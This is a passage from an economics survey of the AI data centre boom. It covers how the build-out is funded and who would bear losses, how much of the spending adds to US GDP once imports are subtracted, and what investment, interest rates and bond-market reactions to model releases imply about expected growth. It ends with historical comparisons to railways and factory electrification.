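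Lenders have also started to distinguish between borrowers. 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) describes investors who look more closely at collateral and lease terms and demand a wider margin from Oracle. Matt Brill, who manages corporate bond investments at Invesco, disagrees with Epoch AI's emphasis and argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine how fast the build-out goes.

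### Less compute, or different losers

The source of funding affects how much companies build when a project would go ahead with one source but not another. This can happen to young AI companies, which depend on guarantees from their suppliers, and to owners of chips whose resale value is too uncertain for lenders. The source can also matter for the whole economy if AI changes total saving or if heavy borrowing raises interest rates. The evidence for these limits is mostly indirect, since the companies that matter most have so far obtained the money they needed.

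For a company as strong as Meta, the choice between bonds, leases and a joint venture probably has much less effect on what it builds. It mainly affects who loses money if AI earns less than investors hope. In Hepp's stress test, a severe fall in AI share prices costs shareholders $10 trillion to $14 trillion, while lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion. The credit losses fall first on private credit funds, and through them on pension plans, endowments and some insurers. Markus' Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026) adds that ordinary households bear the risk when pension funds and insurers hold the debt, and wealthier households bear it when private credit funds do.

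Banks would take losses after other funders, but they could still lose money. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centres, private credit and related utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Most of that money would be safe even in a bad year for AI, because exposure counts everything a bank has lent or promised.

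A change of owner does not stop a data centre from working. Hepp notes that the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s became indispensable even though many of the companies that first owned them failed. Delay is a bigger problem for chips, which would lose about half their value during a two-year legal dispute if they depreciated by 30 percent a year.

Losses can still reduce later construction if the investors who bear them stop lending. Aldasoro and colleagues find that GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, which was small relative to GDP. Who holds the debt can greatly affect whether new data centres are funded, though it may not matter for those that already exist.

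## How much is being invested in compute and what it adds to GDP

Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the United States spends about $840 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them. Some of this spending would have happened without AI. By the third quarter of 2026, total spending was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, or about $440 billion a year, so AI probably accounts for at least half of the total.

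Four American companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, do much of the spending, at home and abroad. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, finds from their accounts that they invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. They plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole, about 2.2 percent of US GDP or 0.6 percent of world output. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

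Estimates of world totals are much rougher. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that about half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. If investment were divided the same way, world spending would be about $1.7 trillion a year, or 1.3 percent of world output. The true figure may be lower, because existing capacity reflects past investment and the current boom may be more concentrated in the United States. CFO Dive reports a forecast of $2.52 trillion for worldwide AI spending in 2026, but that covers more than compute.

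### How to count the investment

None of the usual sources measures AI investment directly. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by US Federal Reserve economists, compares the available sources.

| Source | What it counts | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Purchases of property and equipment, worldwide | Include spending unrelated to AI and leave out much leased capacity |
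| Census Bureau construction data | Building work on US data centres | Leave out the computers inside |
| National accounts | Investment in computers and related equipment in the US | Include ordinary office computers |

Company figures can include a lot besides AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, because the company also owns warehouses and delivery systems. To isolate AI in the national accounts, economists usually extend the spending trend from before 2023 and attribute anything above it to AI. Soto and colleagues warn that this method becomes less reliable each year, as other changes also move spending away from the old trend.

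The sources overlap, so adding their totals would count some spending twice. In the $8.2 billion campus that Van Nieuwerburgh describes, $5.6 billion pays for computing hardware, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power. If Microsoft bought it all, the full $8.2 billion would appear in its accounts. The hardware would also appear in the national accounts, and the building in the construction data. If a developer owned the building and leased it to Microsoft, the construction data would not change, but Microsoft's reported investment could be $2.2 billion lower.

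### Railways, highways and data centres

In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh projected that the United States would add 200 gigawatts of data centre capacity from 2026 to 2032, at a cost of $8.2 trillion. He spread the cost over the eight years from 2025 to 2032, for an average of 2.8 percent of GDP a year. By September he had raised the projection to $10.3 trillion, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. The new total covers 183 gigawatts that companies would finish by 2032 and early spending on another 118 gigawatts.

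| US investment boom | Years | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres, September projection | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |
| AI data centres, March projection | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |

The figures for the earlier booms measure money already spent, while most of the AI figure depends on plans that companies could still cancel. The earlier figures are also averages. Columbia Business School, where Van Nieuwerburgh teaches, describes the AI boom as larger than the railway boom at its peak, but the 2.4 percent figure for railways is an average over 25 years, so the peak must have been higher.

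AI investment also creates less lasting capital. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centres seven to 40 years. About two-thirds of the money goes into equipment, and companies would have to start replacing the first machines before the eight years were over. The table doesn't reflect this difference, because it compares only how much of each year's output the booms used.

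### What $100 of data centre spending adds

GDP is the sum of spending by households, companies, governments and foreign buyers, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the spending figures include goods made abroad, while GDP covers only what the country produces.

Suppose a company spends $80 on equipment and $20 on a building. Furman assumes that imports make up close to 90 percent of spending on computers and about 10 percent of spending on construction. Applying the first figure to all of the equipment gives:

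| | Spending | Imports | US production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $80 | $72 | $8 |
| Building | $20 | $2 | $18 |
| Total | $100 | $74 | $26 |

Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $74 and GDP rises by $26. The imported equipment adds to the GDP of the countries that made it, such as Taiwan for chips and Mexico for assembled servers, and doesn't reduce US GDP.

Data centres add to growth only if spending on them increases. If the company spends $100 again the next year, GDP still includes $26 of data centre production, but this adds nothing to growth. If the company spends $150 instead, data centres add $13 to growth.

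The calculation may miss some American production. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that if the accounts do not fully record the resulting US income as exports of services, they understate what AI adds to US output.

AI-related products rose from 15 percent of US imports in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025 (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Imports of these products grew 73 percent over that period, while all other imports grew 3 percent, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study reported by Fortune (2026).

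### Did data centres drive nearly all US growth in 2025?

In autumn 2025, Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of the year, though it was 4 percent of GDP (reported in Fortune, 2025). Van Nieuwerburgh later wrote that AI investment accounted for essentially all growth in the fourth quarter. He told Columbia Business School that the US would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers."

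Furman's 92 percent counts investment before subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtract imports of computers and related parts. In the first quarter of 2025, this lowers the contribution of technology investment from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. Soto and colleagues do a similar calculation for somewhat different categories, including data centre buildings and power facilities. The table combines the two, using annual rates.

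| Quarter | GDP growth | Contribution after subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −0.6% | 0.3 points |
| Q2 2025 | 3.8% | 0.6 points |
| Q3 2025 | 4.3% | 0.2 points |
| Q4 2025 | 0.2% | 0.14 points |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1% | 0.73 points |

Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that technology investment accounted for around 20 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2025, though the rounded figures in the table give about 15 percent. Consumer spending contributed far more in the second and third quarters, adding 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points.

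Shares of growth can mislead when the economy barely grows, as in the fourth quarter. AI investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after. The economy grew at a rate of only 0.2 percent, according to the latest figures in Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, so even this small addition to output was most of the growth.

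Revisions can change the shares too. The latest figures raise growth from −0.6 to 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and from 3.8 to 4 percent in the second. If the investment figures had stayed the same, the higher growth alone would reduce Furman's 92 percent to just over 70 percent.

CFO Dive still cites a larger estimate, that AI-related investment contributed 0.97 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 points from technology investment in 2000, near the height of the internet boom. The 0.97 figure comes from *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Carpinelli and colleagues' average for the same quarters, after subtracting imports, is less than 0.4 points.

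### The third quarter of 2026

US GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. Brown attributes the upward revision partly to stronger investment in AI and software.

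The revision also raised AI imports. The economist Menzie Chinn finds in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. By this measure, the boom's direct contribution to growth was close to zero in a quarter when spending reached a record. Analysts quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant estimate that imported AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from growth.

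Zero is probably too low, because Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses mostly American labour and materials. Companies also do not install chips as soon as they arrive, and Kommersant links the surge in imports to a tariff on some semiconductor materials that was due to start on 4 December. Any equipment that companies stockpiled would count as an import straight away, but Chinn's investment figure would leave out the matching addition to inventories. Inventories rose strongly that quarter, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), though the figures do not show how much of the increase was AI equipment.

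### What would have happened without the boom

Subtracting imports shows how much of the spending went to American producers, but it cannot show how large the economy would have been without AI, because some of the workers, materials and savings used for AI would have gone into other things. When Furman published the 92 percent figure, he said that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

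Other investment has been weak. Furman finds that private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction of commercial and industrial buildings other than data centres and power facilities fell 13 percent after adjusting for costs. Factory construction fell 22 percent.

The US economy is close to full employment, so data centres compete with other projects for workers. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites widespread reports that businesses cannot find construction workers. He thinks this direct competition now matters more than higher interest rates, though he notes that deportations have also reduced the workforce. Housing depends more on interest rates, and Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports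 that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters because of high mortgage rates.

AI's net effect on GDP depends on how much of this decline in other investment it caused. The decline is worth 0.7 percent of GDP. The additional data centre spending is worth 1.3 percent, but if companies import three-quarters of it, American producers receive only about 0.3 percent. Even if AI caused less than half of the decline, the loss could cancel this direct gain, assuming that the lost investment would have gone mostly to American products. None of these figures separates AI's effect from that of tariffs, deportations or high interest rates in general.

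### Furman's simulation

To estimate the whole effect, Furman used FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasts since 1996. Its 284 equations cover households, companies, government, trade and financial markets. He compared the actual economy with one in which data centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. In the model, the central bank raises interest rates when demand and inflation rise, and the higher rates reduce housing construction and other investment.

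By the third quarter of 2026, the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Including the stock market boom, which makes households richer and encourages them to spend, doubles the effect on GDP to 0.6 percent and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 points. The GDP figures are differences in level after more than two years of heavy spending, so the effect on annual growth is smaller.

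Furman also projects the buildout's future effect on GDP. If spending above trend levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, its expected level at the end of 2026, GDP will be about 0.45 percent higher at the end of 2028 than without the boom. If spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, the gain will be about 0.7 percent. If the buildout ends and the stock market gains disappear, growth will be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after that, which would be a slowdown rather than a recession.

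The FRB/US model may understate these effects. In *What If?*, a page of simulations on his website, Furman notes that the model tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods. It also represents supply chains and the financial system poorly, so a crash that stopped lenders from lending could do more damage than the simulation shows. On the other hand, trade data suggest that companies import even more than the 75 percent Furman assumes, which would reduce the effect of the buildout.

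Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, estimate that US GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage points larger than it would have been if technology investment had followed its 2011–2022 trend. Their estimate includes software and research, which Furman's leaves out, so the two are not directly comparable.

The simulation gives the best available estimate of how much the boom has raised demand, because it allows for both imports and interest rates. It leaves out any increase in what the economy can produce, whether from the new data centres or from using AI at work.

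### Higher prices for chips

Some of the increase in spending pays for higher prices instead of more equipment. Baker reports that US prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after a period of decline. If spending on computers rose 30 percent over a year while prices rose 13.1 percent, companies would get about 15 percent more equipment. Real GDP is adjusted for price changes, so only that 15 percent would count as growth in investment.

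One of the main shortages is of memory chips. AI systems need large amounts of fast memory, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard type of working memory. When DRAM prices rise, American buyers pay more to foreign producers without getting more computing power.

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that software prices have risen too, possibly because companies are adding AI features. These increases, together with those for data centre inputs, have been enough to raise overall inflation. The researchers expect some input prices to keep rising for a time because demand exceeds what factories can make.

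The cost of a given amount of computing has fallen steeply over the longer term. A new AI chip can cost more than the previous one and still do each calculation more cheaply. Price indexes should account for this improvement, but Carpinelli and colleagues note that statistical agencies may struggle to do so for AI servers, which change quickly and often sell under confidential contracts. Errors in the indexes would make official figures for real investment too high or too low.

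### Building data centres and using them

Building a data centre creates demand for construction workers and equipment. Once it opens, it adds to supply by producing computing services. An economy could therefore lose the boost from construction while still gaining from the data centres it had built.

Some of these services count directly towards GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues give the examples of a person who subscribes to ChatGPT, a foreign company that rents an American data centre, and an AI company that pays for computing to train a new model, which counts as investment in research in the national accounts. They estimate that revenue from new AI data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has.

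Carpinelli and colleagues base their estimate on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. Cloud companies rent out such a rack for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and running it costs about $0.2 million a year. At full use, the rack would earn back its cost in roughly five to eight months, though they more cautiously put the payback period at about a year.

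By the earlier calculation, explosive growth at ordinary saving rates would require the whole capital stock to pay for itself in about eight months. AI racks appear to pay for themselves that quickly, but their rents reflect a shortage of computing power and would probably fall if supply caught up. The estimate for racks also uses advertised prices, while large customers usually negotiate their own.

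A rough comparison with actual revenue suggests that the average return on data centres is lower than the return on a fully rented rack. The three largest cloud businesses took in about $350 billion over the four quarters to autumn 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues say that this revenue was growing by well over 20 percent a year, which implies an increase of at least about $60 billion. Large technology companies had invested $245 billion in 2024. If all of that had gone into data centres that paid for themselves in a year, revenue should have risen by several times that $60 billion. The comparison is rough because Meta and others use their data centres mainly for their own products, and some of the investment went into warehouses or unfinished buildings.

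Much of the computing is sold to other businesses, and GDP does not count those sales separately from the goods and services they help produce. If a carmaker spends $1 million on AI services, GDP includes the value of the cars but does not add the $1 million to it. Output rises only if the carmaker produces more or better cars, or if the workers and materials it no longer needs are used to produce something elsewhere.

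## What investment and interest rates say about expected growth

AI will add far more to output if it makes other businesses more productive, but GDP figures cannot show this until it has happened. Companies and lenders have to act on their expectations now, so economists can try to infer those expectations from their actions.

A company buys chips only if it expects them to earn back their cost. Interest rates provide separate evidence about expected growth. Under the Ramsey rule, people who expect to be much richer later will lend today only at a higher rate, so widespread confidence in fast growth should push rates up.

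### The productivity boom implied by investment

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, study investment by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter use forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. They based that estimate on contracts and leases because no company had published a plan for 2027.

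Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output is

Y = z^(1−α) K^α

K is the AI sector's capital, z is its productivity and α is one-third. In rare booms, productivity jumps. Companies want capital in proportion to z, so if productivity doubles, they invest until their capital has doubled.

Wachter and Wachter assume that one boom happened just before 2024. They then calculate how large it must have been to justify investment of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. With depreciation of 25 percent, the $155 billion invested in 2022 was enough to maintain a capital stock of $620 billion. If the boom multiplied productivity by m, companies have to pay for three things, in billions of dollars:

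- 155 to cover depreciation in the first year;
- 620 × (m − 1) to enlarge the capital stock;
- 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m to maintain the larger stock for three more years.

The total comes to 2,452 when m is about 2.7. Such a large boom raises GDP by only about 5 percent, because the AI sector starts at about 3 percent of output and grows by 1.7 times its initial size.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for more booms of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030.

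| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI sector's share of output | GDP added by about 2030 | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.6 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 6.8 points |

The last column compounds growth over seven years. Wachter and Wachter divide the total by seven instead, which gives 8.3 percentage points a year in the singularity scenario. Including normal growth, the economy would grow by around 9 percent a year in that scenario.

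Only the 5 percent figure comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent probability because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a boom will happen. The 20 and 58 percent figures therefore show the effect further booms would have, and investment so far is little evidence of how likely those booms are.

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer the chance of a boom in the years after 2030. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were 1.06 percent of share prices. If investors require a return of about 8 percent after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A 4 percent chance each year of a 2.7-fold jump in productivity produces that growth on average. As the AI sector takes over the economy, GDP growth also approaches 7 percent.

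The simulated outcomes vary widely. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30 percent to GDP by 2050, but 44 percent of the simulated paths have no boom between 2030 and 2050.

This long-run figure is much less reliable than the estimate for 2024 to 2027. The 8 percent return includes an assumed 5 percentage points of compensation for risk. If investors wanted only 3 points, expected dividend growth would be about 4.6 percent and the yearly chance of a boom about 2.7 percent. Companies also buy back their own shares, which raises dividends per share even if the economy grows no faster.

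### Risk, rivals and market power

The estimate of 2.7 assumes that the return investors require from AI companies stays constant, but it does not depend on the level of that return. If the required return fell from 15 to 10 percent, companies would want 22 percent more capital even without a boom, and the implied rise in productivity would be 2.2-fold. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen.

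The effect on GDP depends on the required return. At 15 percent, each dollar of AI capital must earn 40 cents a year, including 25 cents to cover depreciation. Capital receives a third of the AI sector's income in the model, so each dollar must produce $1.20 of output a year. The companies add about $1.05 trillion of capital, which produces about $1.25 trillion a year, or 5 percent of the model's GDP. The gain would be 4.6 percent with a required return of 10 percent, and 6.5 percent with a required return of 25 percent.

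The assumption about capital's share matters more. If owners of compute received two-thirds of the AI sector's income, which seems plausible for a business that runs mostly on machines, the same investment would add only about 2.6 percent to GDP. The model also adds the two sectors' output together at fixed prices, so it leaves out Baumol's effect. That effect would matter most in the singularity scenario, where AI produces well over a third of output.

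If competing companies each hope to win most of the market, their combined investment may be far larger than the market can support. To account for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

This calculation does not remove the problem. Suppose two companies share a market equally and each expects to drive the other out. Both would double their capital even if AI had not improved, and the method would count this as a doubling of productivity. Investment shows that managers expect their own AI businesses to grow several-fold, but not how much of that growth they expect to take from rivals.

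Market power has the opposite effect, because companies that keep prices high by limiting supply build less than competitive ones would. A given amount of investment therefore implies a larger boom. Managers may also be too optimistic, as they were about fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter assumed that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would invest $690 billion in 2026, but by autumn the companies planned to invest at least $30 billion more than that.

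### What fast growth should do to interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect AI either to speed up growth greatly or to cause human extinction. Expected growth raises rates through the Ramsey rule, and expected extinction raises them because people who expect to die have less reason to save. In a standard model, a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

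In a January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later work adds evidence that countries with faster growth, or higher growth expectations, tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a modest or even negative relationship.

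A small chance of very fast growth would be hard to detect in bond yields. In the example in the table below, the economy grows by 2 percent a year for five years and then may grow by 15 percent a year for another five. The example uses the earlier assumptions for the Ramsey rule, with ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1.

| Chance of fast growth | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
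| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 9.5% |

Uncertainty can further weaken the link between expected growth and interest rates. In one of Wachter and Wachter's calculations, AI adds almost four percentage points to expected yearly growth in consumption, but only through rare booms. The safe interest rate rises from 3.6 to 4.2 percent if people are moderately averse to risk, and hardly at all if they are very averse to it, because people want safe savings for the many years without a boom. The extra return that investors require on shares rises by about three percentage points, so expectations of high growth may affect share returns much more than bond yields.

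The effect on interest rates also depends on the type of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mostly gives people more of what they already have, an extra dollar will be worth less to them. If it leads to new medicines or other products that money cannot buy today, people may want to save more to buy them.

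### Real interest rates in late 2026

The usual measure of real interest rates is the yield on TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The ten-year yield was 2.95 percent in early December 2026, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). It was 2.06 percent in July 2025, and its long-term average is 0.99 percent, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026).

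Real rates are therefore high by recent standards but far below where they would be if people confidently expected double-digit growth. If AI growth expectations explained all of the 0.9-point rise since July 2025, it would correspond to an 18 percent chance of fast growth in the example above.

They probably explain much less. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because of growth expectations (The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026)). A fifth of the 0.9 points would correspond to a chance of about 4 percent. ING considers inflation and government deficits the main causes. But in *Is It Real?* (2026), Chinn finds that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in the real rate, which suggests that higher expected inflation was not the main cause.

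Heavy borrowing can also raise real rates, even if nobody expects faster growth. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise in real yields across major economies to bond sales by AI companies and governments. A high real rate alone doesn't show whether lenders expect to be richer or just have more borrowers to choose from.

### How bond yields move when new models come out

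One way to separate AI from other influences is to track yields when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this with releases of major AI models. The first version covered 15 release dates from five developers, according to MIT Sloan. Long-term yields typically fell by more than 0.1 percentage points, whereas by Chow and colleagues' argument, good news about AI should raise them.

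A revision from July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. Andrews and Farboodi compare yields over the 15 and 30 trading days before and after each release. Average yields again fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

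Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain this by repeating the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many kinds of bonds, chance alone would produce a result as extreme about 4 percent of the time with the shorter window and 13 percent with the longer one. The evidence is weaker in a second test, which shifts the yield data in time and gives 8 and 15 percent.

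They also used forecasts from the website Metaculus to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. After 17 releases, the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier. Yields clearly fell around these releases, and with the shorter window, such a result would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Yields did not change significantly around the 13 disappointing releases.

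The study gives fairly good evidence that news about AI affects bonds, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Its thirty windows of about 60 trading days overlap heavily, since together they are more than twice as long as the period studied. Other events can also move yields just as much. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that an AI scare helped lower ten-year yields by 0.09 percentage points on 15 October 2026.

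### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large.

Changes in the risk of an extreme event cannot be the only cause of the price movements around the releases. Ordinary bonds and TIPS would both be worthless after human extinction, so a change in that risk should not affect the price of one compared with the other. But ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive compared with TIPS, so investors must also have changed their minds about futures in which people are still alive and trading.

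Yields could also fall because investors expect growth to benefit only a few people. The economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy where AI can automate most human labour. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to owners of risky assets, while the savers who set the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer. Caballero reaches a similar result and attributes it to rich owners saving more of their income.

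*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after those of models that anyone can download. This fits the idea that investors care who will benefit, since downloadable models may spread the gains more widely. But the difference could have other causes, and it is one more comparison within a small sample.

Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower yields on government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this explanation, because the cost of insuring against a US default barely changed around the releases.

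### What investment and interest rates show together

Investment and interest rates respond differently to some expectations, so together they narrow down what people might believe.

| What people expect | Investment in compute | Real interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth that benefits most people | Higher | Higher |
| Fast growth that benefits a few owners | Higher | Higher or lower |
| A small chance of very fast growth | Higher | Slightly higher |
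| A contest for customers, without faster growth | Higher | Slightly higher because of borrowing |
| Human extinction | Lower | Higher |

Record investment and a ten-year real interest rate near 3 percent fit the three middle rows best. This is good evidence that most investors do not confidently expect widely shared, double-digit growth within ten years, but it does little to show which of the three rows is right.

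Investors may also be wrong, as Chow and colleagues recognise. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why the growth that Silicon Valley expected had not appeared in interest rates (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)). Someone who thinks rates are too low can bet against bonds, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. As in the bet between Moll and MacAskill, winnings would also be worth less in a much richer world, and nothing after human extinction. Bond yields could therefore stay too low for a long time even if some investors correctly foresaw fast growth.

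## What earlier waves of technology investment did for productivity

Investors have misjudged new technologies before. Railways, electric power and computers all made the economy more productive, but American factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, and the boost from computers lasted less than ten years.

### Railways

In 1964, when many historians thought railways had been indispensable to American growth, the economist Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been without them in 1890. He estimated the cost of carrying the same goods by canal, river and wagon, then subtracted the actual cost of sending them by rail. Economists call the difference the social saving. Fogel put it at no more than 5 percent of national output, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*. He also disputed the belief that the early iron industry had depended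 on orders from railway builders.

*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) used land prices instead of freight costs to estimate the economic effect of railways. Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated each county's "market access", roughly the number of people it could trade with, giving less weight to distant customers because they cost more to reach. Farmland became more valuable where railways improved market access. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of US farmland by 60 percent, a yearly loss of about 3.2 percent of national output. This is somewhat more than Fogel's comparable figure for agriculture.

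Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg reached a much higher figure in 2019 by including manufacturing. According to a summary by the US think tank ITIF (2020), they estimated that doubling a county's access to railways raised its manufacturing productivity by 43 percent between 1860 and 1880. They also estimated that GDP in 1890 would have been about 25 percent lower without railways.

Fogel's method assumes that businesses already use labour, materials and machines up to the point where another dollar of inputs produces a dollar of goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that many manufacturers stopped well short of that point. If another $100 of inputs would have produced $130 of goods, a railway that led a factory to buy those inputs created $30 of value that the saving on freight leaves out. The higher estimate therefore depends on how inefficient the economy was to begin with, which is hard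 to measure for the 1800s.

The first American railways opened around 1830. Spread over the next 60 years, Fogel's 5 percent amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate to about 0.5 points.

### Electricity and the redesign of factories

Power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, according to History News Network, and American factories probably began using electric motors in 1883. But motors drove only about 5 percent of factory machinery in 1899, and their share did not reach half until around 1920 (David 1990, *The Dynamo & the Computer*). By 1929 it was 78 percent.

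Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories worked before electric motors. A steam engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor stayed the same. Later, owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft.

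The big gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production, so materials moved through the factory without doubling back. They could stop one department while the others kept working. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.

All this required a new factory. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that the delay occurred mainly because it was not profitable to replace factories that still worked. Electricity from public power stations also remained fairly expensive until its price fell during the First World War.

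Devine reproduces figures by the economist John Kendrick that show how sudden the change was. The table gives the changes in US manufacturing over two decades.

| | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | +71% | +8% |
| Hours worked | +25% | −5% |
| Output | +41% | +64% |
| Output per hour | +12% | +72% |
| Output per unit of capital | −18% | +52% |

In the first decade, manufacturers added a great deal of capital, but output per worker rose little. In the second, they added hardly any capital, and output per hour rose by almost three-quarters. Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades.

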